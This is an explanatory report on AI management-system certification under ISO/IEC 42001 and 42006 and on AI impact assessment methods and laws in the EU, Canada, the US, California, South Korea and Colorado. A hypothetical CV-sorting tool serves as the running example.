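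The law can still provide one. The vendor's policy commits it to meet applicable requirements, so a gap that plainly broke discrimination law would be hard to reconcile with that policy. The auditors need to know the legal obligations that apply to AI, but they judge the management system and do not rule on whether the tool is legal.

ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, gives guidance on managing AI risk and can help companies choose criteria. It adapts ISO 31000, a general risk management standard, to AI. Its sections cover leadership, responsibilities, resources, consultation and the risk management process itself, according to a NIST crosswalk. Because it is guidance, companies cannot be certified to it. ISO/IEC 42001 refers readers to it for advice on how much risk to take and how to run the process, and certifiers have to use audit teams that know it.

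The organisation also chooses the scope of its management system under clause 4.3, but it must consider its circumstances and the requirements of interested parties, and document the scope. The "organisation" can be part of a larger company, in which case "top management" means the people who run that part. The CV-sorting vendor could limit the scope to a chatbot that answers recruiters' questions about invoices. It would then hold a genuine ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, although no auditor had examined how it manages the tool that ranks people.

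### How certification works

Certifiers of management systems follow a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate goes through these steps:

1. **Application.** The company proposes a scope. The certifier works out how long the audit should take and which experts it needs.
2. **Stage 1 audit.** The auditors read the policy, the risk criteria, the Statement of Applicability and other documents, and judge whether the company is ready for the full audit.
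3. **Stage 2 audit.** The auditors check whether staff do what the documents describe. At the CV-sorting vendor, they might pick several releases of the tool and ask for the bias test and impact assessment behind each.
4. **Decision.** Someone who did not take part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate. The company has to correct any major failure first.
5. **Surveillance.** The certifier returns at least once a year for a smaller audit, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate.
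6. **Recertification.** A certificate typically lasts three years. The company needs a new audit of the whole system to renew it.

Since July 2025, certifiers have also had an AI-specific standard, ISO/IEC 42006, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025). It adds to the requirements of ISO/IEC 17021-1, and accreditation bodies can use it to judge whether a certifier is competent.

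Several of its rules protect the certifier's independence. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". It may teach public courses if it gives only generic, publicly available information.

An auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection and at least one year related to AI, plus 24 hours of training and earlier experience of auditing management systems. Together, the team must know all the Annex A controls and understand impact assessment and bias. It must also be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously harmed people back to the part of the management system that failed. Team leaders normally need experience of three AI audits, but during a transition period of up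 to two years after the year of publication, three information-security audits can count instead. This helps certifiers find enough people while the field is new, but an information-security auditor may have little practice in judging whether an AI system, such as a hiring tool, treats people fairly.

Clients can keep some material from the auditors. Before the audit, the certifier asks whether any information, such as source code or raw data, is too confidential to show. The audit goes ahead if the certifier thinks it can audit the management system adequately without that material; otherwise the client has to arrange access first. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore does not imply that anyone outside the company has seen the model's code or training data.

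The certificate must identify the version of the Statement of Applicability it is based on and state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The vendor could advertise that it holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its management system, but that certificate would not allow it to put a "certified" mark on the ranking tool.

### AI developers with certificates

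Several of the largest AI developers hold certificates. Google Cloud announced its certificate in December 2024 (Manfra, 2024) and Anthropic announced its own the following month (Anthropic, 2025), so both were first certified before ISO/IEC 42006 existed. The scopes below come from Google Cloud's page, OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page, a Microsoft announcement and an Anthropic support article.

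| Developer | What it states about scope |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lists the certificate in an article about commercial products such as Claude for Work and its API |
| Google Cloud | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app |
| Microsoft | Azure AI Foundry Models, including Azure OpenAI models, and Security Copilot |
| OpenAI | Consumer and business AI products and models, in its role as AI producer and AI provider |

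Certification therefore means quite different things for Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI describes its certification as covering its consumer and business products generally, while Microsoft's announcement names one family of models and one security product. Anthropic's original announcement named no products. The Cloud Security Alliance's public *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) does not show a scope either, so a customer who wants the exact wording has to look at the certificate, which Anthropic makes available through its Trust Center.

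A supplier's certificate does not cover its customers. Microsoft tells customers that they can speed up their compliance by "inheriting governance controls" from its certified services. This may save the CV-sorting vendor some paperwork if it builds on one of those services. But the vendor decides which CVs to test, what the scores mean and what to tell employers, and Microsoft's auditor did not examine those decisions.

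### What a certificate proves

A certificate shows that an independent auditor examined a company's management system within a stated scope and found that it met the requirements. A customer learns more from this than from a company's own claim to follow the NIST framework. A vendor with no risk criteria, no impact assessments or no internal audits should fail the audit.

ISO/IEC 42001 certification does not show that a particular AI system works well. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which deals with AI in physical systems such as robotaxis, notes that conformity to the standard does not certify the safety or security of a deployed system. Assessing performance, safety or security requires tests and audits of the system itself.

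Certifiers of older management systems add similar warnings. Google has held a quality management certificate from EY CertifyPoint since June 2021. The certificate states that such audits rely on samples and that it does not express "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization". It also gives no immunity from legal obligations. The same warning applies to audits of AI management, which also rely on samples and follow the same general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. If the CV-sorting vendor releases 40 versions of its tool in a year and the auditors examine five, they could easily miss the one that was released untested.

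Certificates can also go out of date. *SECure* (2020), a proposal for a social and environmental certificate for AI, recommends a very short lifespan for certificates because AI systems change so quickly. It also recommends including the Statement of Applicability in the certificate so that the public can see what the assessment covered. ISO/IEC 42006 only partly meets this recommendation, because the certificate must name the statement's version but need not include its contents. The three-year term is easier to defend, since a management system changes more slowly than a model and the auditors return every year. Customers still cannot assume that the auditors have examined the process behind the latest release.

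Certifiers also have a commercial reason to be lenient. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) describes this problem in privacy seals, which companies join to show that they protect personal data. If a seal's operator punishes members severely, they may leave for a less demanding seal, but if it rarely punishes anyone, the seal loses its value as a guarantee. The paper's main example is Safe Harbor, which let US companies receive personal data from the EU if they joined a scheme that was supposed to guarantee adequate privacy. The EU's Court of Justice invalidated Safe Harbor in 2015.

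This argument applies only partly to ISO/IEC 42001. Companies choose and pay their certifiers, so a strict certifier can lose business to a more lenient one. However, accreditation bodies supervise certifiers, while ordinary seals may have no such oversight, and the ban on consulting removes one source of income that could make certifiers reluctant to fail a client. These safeguards depend on accreditation bodies noticing when a certifier is too lenient, which is difficult if audit reports and Statements of Applicability remain private.

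*LAAF* (2026) calls the evidence on adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 thin, because accredited certification began only in 2024–2025. A three-year certificate issued in December 2024 is not due for renewal until late 2027, so few companies have completed a full cycle.

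## Standards and methods for AI impact assessment

ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, gives guidance on AI impact assessment, the study of how one system may affect people and society. The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), is intended for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. It offers a method for the assessments that clause 6.1.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 already requires of certified companies. The Council of Europe and the Canadian government have their own methods, which grade harm quite differently.

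### Harm to people and risk to the organisation

When managers assess risks to their company, they look for events that could lose it money or customers or damage its reputation. In an impact assessment, they start with the people the system affects. The two assessments often reach similar results, because a company that harms people may have to pay for it. They differ when the people harmed are few, do not know what happened or cannot afford to complain.

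Suppose an employer receives 20,000 applications a year, and its CV-sorting tool saves recruiters six minutes on each. That saves 2,000 hours, worth €80,000 at €40 an hour. Four hundred of the applicants once stopped working because of an illness. The tool marks nearly all of them down for the gap in their work history, and 60 lose an interview they would otherwise have had, without learning why. The employer's lawyers put the chance of a successful claim at 2% a year and its cost at €200,000, so the expected loss is €4,000 a year.

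On these figures the employer gains €76,000 a year, so a risk assessment centred on the employer would rate the problem as minor. An impact assessment would record that 60 people lost a chance at a job because they had been ill, whether or not any of them sued. It could leave out risks that affect only the company, such as a rival selling a cheaper tool.

The two kinds of assessment overlap in practice. NIST and the EU's AI Act both count harm to people as risk, and ISO/IEC expect organisations to use the findings of an impact assessment in their overall risk assessment. Information can get lost in the transfer. For example, if the employer enters only the €4,000 in its risk register, its directors won't learn about the 60 applicants.

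### The process in ISO/IEC 42005

The published standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), covers the assessment process in clause 5 and the resulting document in clause 6.

In clause 5, ISO's advice on **timing** recommends assessing a system throughout its life, from design to monitoring after release. The organisation decides how often to do this and when it can reuse an old assessment. According to the final draft, the organisation should consider a new assessment if the system's purpose, users, data, performance, location or legal setting changes, and should finish it before making the change. For example, if the CV-sorting vendor decided to sell its tool in Quebec, it would reassess the tool before ranking any French CVs.

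An organisation with many systems can use a shorter assessment to find those that need a full one. If it reserves full assessments for "high-risk" systems, it should write down its definition of the term. ISO/IEC leave that definition to the organisation, so a vendor of applicant-screening software could exempt its own tool by limiting "high-risk" to systems that reject applicants without human involvement.

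The assessment can cover a whole system or one component, such as a new feature that summarises CVs. The organisation should assign people to set the scope, provide resources, contact those who can contribute and arrange approval. The final draft advises the organisation to consider these people's experience, competence and access to information, but does not list independence from the team that built the system.

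Clause 5.7 covers **thresholds** for sensitive uses, restricted uses and impact scales. A sensitive use is one that can have a significant adverse impact on individuals, groups or societies. A restricted use is one constrained by laws, contracts or the organisation's own policies. The vendor might treat any use that affects someone's chance of getting a job as sensitive, and ban the use of its tool for dismissals.

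The rest of clause 5 covers performing the assessment, analysing the results, recording and reporting them, approval, and monitoring and review. At the vendor, a product manager might write the assessment, and a director whose bonus does not depend on sales might approve it. Staff could then compare the predicted shortlisting rates with the actual ones every three months.

### What the document contains

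Clause 6 sets out the contents of the written assessment. The right-hand column shows what the vendor might write.

| Subject | Possible entry for the CV-sorting tool |
|---|---|
| System description, capabilities and purpose | Ranks applicants for office jobs by comparing their CVs with the job advertisement |
| Intended and unintended uses | Intended to help recruiters decide which CVs to read first, not to choose staff for redundancy |
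| Data and their quality | 300,000 past applications, few of them from people over 55 |
| Algorithms and models | A language model from another company, which the vendor adjusted on past hiring decisions |
| Deployment environment | Employers in Ireland, English only, with recruiters who spend under a minute on each CV |
| Interested parties | Applicants directly; also recruiters, trade unions and job centres |
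| Benefits and harms | Faster replies for everyone, but lower ranks for people with a past illness |
| Failures and foreseeable misuse | Recruiters reject everyone below a certain score without reading the CVs |
| Measures | Ignore gaps in employment, and have recruiters read a random sample of low-ranked CVs |

The section on benefits and harms is the longest in clause 6, at about three pages. Annex C adds a taxonomy of harms and benefits, Annex D explains how to coordinate with other assessments, such as those on privacy, and Annex E provides a template.

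Some definitions affect what an assessor will look for. An "interested party" includes anyone who believes that a decision affects them, so the vendor should not ignore applicants merely because it thinks their complaints are unfounded. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is narrower, because it covers only the predictable behaviour of intended users. The tool's intended users are recruiters, so the definition does not cover an applicant who hides text in a CV to raise its rank. The vendor would need to address this elsewhere, perhaps as a security failure.

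ISO/IEC 42005 is guidance and has no requirements to certify against, so a vendor that assesses its tool without considering applicants has ignored only a recommendation.

### HUDERIA

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a method called HUDERIA for assessing the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its Committee of Ministers approved the general methodology in February 2025 and supporting materials on risk factors in February 2026. Both appear in the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026). Like ISO/IEC 42005, HUDERIA is voluntary, and governments and companies can use all or part of it.

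HUDERIA has four elements: an analysis of the system's context, engagement with stakeholders, a detailed assessment of risks and impacts, and a plan to reduce them. The context analysis includes "zero questions" about whether to build the system at all, such as whether existing methods would solve the problem better. An employer with 50 applicants a year might conclude that its recruiters can read the CVs themselves. Users can also stop after the context analysis if the system is unlikely to affect anyone's rights, or if they abandon it as incompatible with those rights.

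The method grades each possible harm by four variables, the first three of which make up its severity:

- **Scale** is the seriousness of the harm. Losing a job opportunity is worse than receiving a late reply.
- **Scope** covers how many people the harm affects and for how long, as well as their vulnerability.
- **Reversibility** is how far someone could restore the affected people to their earlier position. The employer could invite a wrongly rejected applicant to a new interview, but not if it has already filled the post.
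- **Probability** is the likelihood that the harm will occur.

HUDERIA users also consider what proportion of a group a harm affects. In the earlier example, people with a past illness were 2% of the applicants, but the tool marked down nearly all of them. An assessor who looked only at the proportion of all applicants harmed would underrate that harm.

The Council of Europe does not prescribe a formula for combining the variables, and the choice can change the result. Suppose the vendor grades two harms from 1 to 4, with 4 as the worst:

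| Harm | Scale | Scope | Reversibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a past illness lose interviews | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Rejected applicants receive an unclear letter | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

If the vendor multiplies all four grades, the lost interviews score 24 and the unclear letters 16. If it adds the three parts of severity and multiplies the sum by probability, the lost interviews score 16 and the letters 24. Both formulas look reasonable, but each would lead the vendor to fix a different problem first. HUDERIA suggests considering both grave harms to a few people and slight harms to many, and leaves the method to the authorities or the project team. If the team picks its formula before grading the harms, it at least cannot choose the one that gives the most convenient answer.

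### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canadian federal departments must complete a standard questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, when they automate administrative decisions. In 2023, the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* extended the underlying rules to internal services such as hiring, so they would cover a department that used a CV-sorting tool on its own applicants.

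The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* dates from 28 May 2026. It has 65 questions that add points for risk and 41 that add points for measures to reduce it. The last column of the table gives invented scores for the hiring tool.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score | Hiring tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 8 |
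| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 32 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | **95** |

The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the system's impact level. A score of up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), up to 50% is Level II (moderate), up to 75% is Level III (high), and above 75% is Level IV (very high).

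The hiring tool's raw score is 95 out of 169, or 56%, which would put it at Level III. If the department earns at least 80% of the 77 available mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the raw score. Suppose it earns 6 points for consultation and 56 for other measures. The total of 62 is 80.5% of the maximum, so the score falls to 80.75, or 48%, and the tool drops to Level II.

With one mitigation point fewer, the department would have 79.2%, receive no deduction and stay at Level III. The level determines which safeguards the department must adopt. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. One point for an extra audit trail or consultation could therefore determine whether the department may let the software make that decision. However, the deduction changes the level only when the score is near a boundary. A tool with a raw score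 of 110 would fall from 65% to 55% and remain at Level III.

The scoring instructions also have a serious weakness. Departments that do not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is sensible for mitigation questions, since no department should earn points for a safeguard that may not exist. But on risk questions, a department that has never checked how its tool treats disabled applicants could get a lower risk score than one that checked and found a problem.

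Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before the system goes into use. They publish the final version on a government website and should update it on a schedule and when the system's functions or scope change.

### Self-assessment

Under all three methods, the organisation that wants to use or sell the system normally assesses it. Its staff know the system well, but they may have spent a year building it and be reluctant to find a reason to stop. They may also lack the skills to assess it. Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact* describes a study based on 38 interviews with suppliers, users and experts in five EU countries. The Fundamental Rights Agency's press release, *FRA report calls for effective fundamental rights assessment of high-risk AI* (2025), says that many people in the field do not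 know how to assess or reduce risks to fundamental rights systematically. Riehle's *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* summarises the conclusion that self-assessments are often insufficient because assessors have gaps in their knowledge and may do only the minimum needed to comply.

Organisations can also assess a system too late. In testimony on openparliament.ca, a witness said the only assessment they knew of for ArriveCAN, a Canadian border app, came a year and a half after the app launched. The witness added that the government had updated the app many times without doing the new assessments its own directive required.

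One remedy is independent review. Canada requires peer review for systems at Level II and above, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, and departments must publish the findings or a summary before launch. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined a completed assessment and peer review of a system that sorts Canadian visitor visa applications by complexity and automatically approves the eligibility of some applicants. Officers make every refusal and the final decision on each application. The National Research Council reviewed the model, praised its decision tree as transparent and recommended experiments with more complex models. The immigration department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain.

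That review gave the department useful outside criticism, mainly of the modelling. It did much less to test the department's claim that the system had "little to no impact" on applicants' rights and freedoms. Outsiders would struggle to test such a claim themselves. In an older assessment of an immigration system, the same department wrote that it might keep that system's rules secret to protect the integrity of the wider immigration system (IRCC, 2023).

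Another remedy is an independent moderator. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports on 15 Dutch projects, nearly all in government bodies, that tried the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), a discussion guide from Utrecht University. Groups of three to twenty people, including lawyers and technical staff, had about five hours to work through it. Sceptical participants were pleasantly surprised by the discussions, and one organisation found problems that it needed to act on, including some outside the project. Several organisations could not tell when they had answered a question well enough. Straatman and colleagues warn that teams may treat the guide as a "checkbox", and they recommend a moderator who is independent of the subject matter.

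The Dutch results are good evidence that structured discussion helps staff notice problems, but weak evidence that it protects the public. The organisations had volunteered, the researchers had run the sessions they were evaluating, and the study collected participants' opinions but did not measure whether the algorithms treated people better afterwards.

### Value judgements in a score

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that Canada's Treasury Board decided how many points each answer is worth by judging how significant each question was relative to the others. In the current version of the questionnaire, questions about data are worth up to 55 points and those about the system's impact up to 52. A reader might reasonably think that harm to people should count for more than the type and source of the data, but cannot tell from the final percentage that anyone chose this weighting.

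The questionnaire has also changed over time, which makes published scores hard to compare. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that prioritises recalculations of employment insurance claims, a raw score of 27 put the system at Level II. With the current maximum of 169, the same score would be 16%, or Level I. The department probably used an older version with a lower maximum. One earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 risk questions instead of 65.

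Fixed answers also leave little room for explanation. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticised the Canadian questionnaire for asking subjective yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stakes of a decision are very high, with no opportunity to elaborate. The government added more detailed questions in June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. But Das and colleagues found that only nine of the 65 risk questions in the visa assessment asked for a long answer. That assessment rated the system "moderate" overall (Level II). The department justified its lower rating for rights partly by noting that the system automates only positive decisions, but it said little about how sorting applications affected the way officers later handled them.

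Even an accurate measurement may miss part of the harm. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the example of a company that keeps its face recognition system's accuracy for young Black women within 10% of its accuracy for older white men. That figure does not measure the distress or financial loss of someone the system repeatedly fails to recognise.

Supporters of scoring can reply that every method involves value judgements and that Canada at least publishes its weights. A company that follows ISO/IEC 42005 or HUDERIA can make the same judgements in private and change them for each system. Fixed weights also make it harder for a department to argue its way to a lower level. These are strong reasons to publish the questions, answers and weights together, but they do not justify relying on the level alone, since two Level II systems may have received their points for entirely different reasons.

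### Consulting the people affected

None of the three methods requires consultation with affected people to complete an assessment. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42005 lists research, sales, security and legal staff and labour representatives among those who can contribute. Applicants could contribute only as "other relevant interested parties". HUDERIA describes a detailed process for engaging stakeholders, in which assessors also reflect on how their own backgrounds limit what they notice, but the process is optional. As of April 2026, the Council of Europe had not yet published the detailed questions and examples for it.

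In Canada, consultation is worth 10 of the 77 mitigation points. A department that consulted nobody could still earn the other 67, which is 87% of the maximum and enough to qualify for the deduction.

Organisations have practical reasons to hesitate before consulting affected people. Consultation takes time and money, and the people most at risk may be the hardest to reach. Some of the Dutch organisations doubted that a citizens' panel would add anything. Experts can also speak for affected people to some extent. The department's consultations on the visa system included academics, the federal privacy commissioner's office and immigration lawyers.

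Experts may still miss what matters to applicants. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) warns that evaluators who work without affected communities may measure their own assumptions. To compare the visa assessment with applicants' experience, Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration and closely read the roughly 5% that were specifically about visitor visas. Applicants compared their bank balances and waiting times to guess how the government made decisions. Some described how a delay or refusal would affect them. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth, and after one refusal she feared that another would harm their later applications.

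These posts do not show that the software harmed anyone. Reddit users are not a representative sample, and the applicants rarely mentioned an algorithm, so staff shortages or other causes could explain the delays. But a system that sorts applications can change how long people wait, and before rating the system's effects, the department could have asked applicants how a long wait would affect them.

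## Laws that require impact assessments

ISO/IEC 42005 and HUDERIA are voluntary, but some organisations have to assess their AI by law. This duty depends on who uses the system, for what purpose and where. The table compares five sets of rules and shows how each applies to a private employer that uses the vendor's tool to sort CVs.

| Rules | Who must assess | Does the duty cover the private employer? | Who receives the result | Publication |
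|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance | No | A market surveillance authority | A summary, from public authorities only |
| GDPR, Article 35 | Whoever decides why and how to process personal data | Almost certainly | Usually nobody outside the organisation | Not required |
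| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | No | The White House budget office, on request | An inventory of systems and any waivers |
| California's privacy regulations | Businesses under the state's privacy act | Only if the tool largely replaces human decisions | The state privacy agency, which can demand the full report | Not required |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Companies that offer high-impact AI | The duty falls on the vendor, which must "make efforts" | No named recipient | Not required |

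### Article 27 of the AI Act

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires certain deployers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except for systems used in critical infrastructure. The duty covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, such as social housing. It also covers anyone who uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

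Most private employers are therefore outside Article 27, even though the Act classes recruitment as high-risk. A city council that ranks applicants with the CV-sorting tool has to assess it, but a supermarket chain using it for similar jobs does not.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows the six elements of the assessment. The examples are what the council might write.

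- **(a) Process.** The deployer describes the processes in which it will use the system, in line with the intended purpose. At the council, the tool orders the CVs, and two recruiters then choose whom to interview.
- **(b) Period and frequency.** The council will use the tool for three years, for about 40 vacancies a year.
- **(c) People affected.** The deployer lists the categories of people and groups that its use is likely to affect "in the specific context". The council lists applicants in general, and separately those over 55 and those returning to work after an illness.
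- **(d) Risks of harm.** The deployer sets out the specific risks to those groups and takes the provider's information into account. If the vendor's instructions disclose that few of its test CVs came from people over 55, the council has to consider what that means for older applicants.
- **(e) Human oversight.** The deployer describes how people will oversee the system, according to the instructions for use.
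- **(f) Response.** The deployer sets out what it will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and its complaints procedure.

None of the six elements requires a test, a severity grade or a conversation with an applicant. *Proposing PaFRIA*, which describes a participatory method, points out that recital 96 of the Act suggests involving stakeholders, but recitals only explain the law and do not create duties.

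After the assessment, the deployer notifies the market surveillance authority of the results and submits a completed template. The deployer does not need the authority's approval, so the council could start ranking applicants without waiting for a reply. The EU's AI Office must write the template. A draft is out for comment, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. Public bodies that want more help can use ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which divides the work into five phases.

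Article 27 of the EU AI Act does not require deployers to publish any part of their impact assessments. Under Annex VIII to the Act as adopted in 2024, public authorities must enter a summary of the findings in an EU database, parts of which are closed to the public. A bank that assesses its credit-scoring system does not have to enter a summary.

The amendment that the European Union adopted in July 2026 changed only paragraphs 4 and 5 of the article, leaving the list of deployers, the six elements and the notice to the authority as they were. Under the original paragraph 4, if a deployer had already met some of these obligations through a data protection impact assessment, the new assessment had to "complement" the old one. The deployer may now instead cross-refer to the relevant sections of the earlier document or copy them in, and paragraph 5 requires the template to allow this where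 relevant. The amendment saves deployers some rewriting, but an authority that receives only a cross-reference will have to ask for the other document.

The same regulation postponed the duty to December 2027 and may also have narrowed it. Systems already on the market are exempt, and Recital 39 extends this exemption to later copies of the same type and model if the design stays the same. A bank that buys an old, unchanged scoring product in 2028 could argue that it doesn't have to carry out an assessment.

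### Article 35 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives most duties to the controller, which is whoever decides why and how to process personal data. Under Article 35, a controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment before processing that is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Such processing includes systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

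That example closely fits the supermarket chain, because the chain scores every applicant and relies on the scores to choose whom to interview. Article 27 of the AI Act does not require the chain to do an impact assessment, but the GDPR almost certainly would.

The assessment has four required parts:

1. A description of the processing and its purposes.
2. An assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes.
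3. An assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms.
4. The measures planned to address those risks.

The second part has no direct counterpart among the six elements of Article 27. The chain would have to ask, for example, whether it needs to analyse gaps in employment to fill a checkout job. The data protection side can also cover much more. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, which combines the two assessments in 64 pages, has sections on the legal basis for the processing, collecting no more data than necessary, accuracy, and people's rights to see, correct and erase their data.

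Article 35 also requires more consultation than Article 27. The controller must seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives "where appropriate", so the chain would need a reason for not asking applicants or a trade union.

The GDPR is weaker on disclosure. The controller has to consult the data protection authority only if the assessment shows a high risk that the controller cannot sufficiently reduce. A controller that overestimates its safeguards will conclude that the remaining risk is low, and then has no duty to send the assessment to anyone, though the authority can still demand it in an investigation. Some of these rules may change because the EU is revising the GDPR. A note from the Council of the EU (2026) describes a compromise text that would amend fourteen of the GDPR's articles.

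### Federal agencies in the United States

No general US statute requires companies to assess the impact of their AI, but the White House requires federal agencies to do so. Memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. According to ML Strategies (2025), a consultancy, the term covers AI whose output is the basis for decisions about matters such as civil rights, employment, credit, housing, health and safety. A federal department that shortlisted applicants with a CV-sorting tool would probably be using high-impact AI.

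The agency must test the system and complete an impact assessment before using it, then monitor it for adverse effects. The assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefits, the quality of its data, and its potential effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. If the agency cannot reduce the risks properly, it must stop using the AI, a requirement stated more plainly here than in any of the EU rules on impact assessment.

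Agencies had 365 days to document that they followed the practices, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of them, including the assessment, but must report the waiver to OMB and release it publicly. Agencies must also publish an inventory of their AI at least once a year and justify their waivers and risk determinations, according to the law firm Hunton. Hunton's list of what agencies must publish doesn't include completed assessments, so the public could more easily learn why an agency skipped an assessment than what a completed one found.

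The duty is also easier to remove than one in a statute, since a later administration can replace the memorandum without asking Congress.

### California and South Korea

California requires impact assessments, known as risk assessments, under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. They apply to businesses covered by the CCPA that process personal information in ways that count as a significant risk under the rules. One example is using automated technology to make a significant decision, such as whether to hire someone.

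That technology is defined narrowly, as technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so an employer whose recruiters read the CVs and make their own choices could fall outside the definition. The vendor is more likely to need an assessment, because the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) lists another trigger: processing personal information to train automated technology for significant decisions. A vendor that is subject to the act and adjusts its model on past job applications would meet that description.

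The business records its purpose, the data it uses, the benefits, the negative effects on consumers and its safeguards. It regularly sends the agency information about its completed assessments, but hands over a full report only if the agency or the state's attorney general demands it (Future of Privacy Forum, 2025). The first submissions are due in April 2028, according to the National Law Review, so nobody will be able to judge how carefully companies complete them for some time.

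South Korea's duty is the weakest of the five. The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The law firm Cooley (2026) writes that companies offering products or services with high-impact AI must "make efforts" to assess the effects on fundamental rights beforehand. High-impact areas include recruitment, loan decisions and, in CSET's translation of the act, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, the assessment of school students. The Korean duty falls on the company that offers the system, whereas Article 27 of the EU's AI Act places the duty on the deployer.

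A regulator would struggle to punish a vendor that made a modest effort and produced a poor assessment. The act relies partly on an incentive, because state bodies that buy high-impact AI must give priority to products that have been assessed. Buyers may learn little about the results of the assessment. Chambers, a legal publisher, describes a draft decree under which companies post the main points of their risk management plan, their methods of explanation, their measures to protect users and the name of a responsible person. The list does not include the findings of the impact assessment.

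### Colorado's two acts

In May 2024, Colorado adopted one of the first broad state laws on AI. The state repealed the law two years later, before it took effect.

The 2024 act, SB 24-205, would have required deployers of high-risk AI to complete an impact assessment every year and after any substantial modification. The assessment would have covered the system's purpose, foreseeable risks of discrimination, data, performance metrics and monitoring plans. The attorney general could have asked to see it, but the deployer would not have had to publish it.

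The 2024 act also favoured companies that followed standards. Under its affirmative defence, a company could escape liability for a violation by proving that it had found and corrected the violation itself, for example through testing, and otherwise complied with a recognised risk management framework. The act named NIST's AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as such frameworks.

Businesses criticised the risk management and impact assessment duties in Colorado's AI act as too broad, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM. The act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the AI developer xAI sued in April and that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. The attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed that he would not enforce the act that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis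 signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) removes the duty to carry out impact assessments. It instead requires those who develop or use automated technology that materially influences important decisions, including hiring, to give notice and keep records. A vendor of CV-sorting software, for example, has to give employers a description of the tool's intended uses, training data and known limitations. The employer has to tell applicants about the tool beforehand. An employer that rejects an applicant has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the tool played. The applicant can then correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

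A rejected applicant may find a notice more useful than an assessment that stays in the employer's files, but each notice covers only one person. Suppose the tool marks down 60 applicants because they were once ill. The 2024 act would have required the employer to look for such patterns. Under the new act, each of the 60 receives a notice about their own rejection, and nobody has to compare the cases. The vendor has to disclose only the limitations it knows about, so it doesn't have to report this problem if it never tested for it.

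Companies still have reasons to test, because the new act confirms that both developers and deployers can be liable under the state's discrimination laws. Courts must divide the fault between them, and the act voids most contract terms that would make one pay for the other's discrimination.

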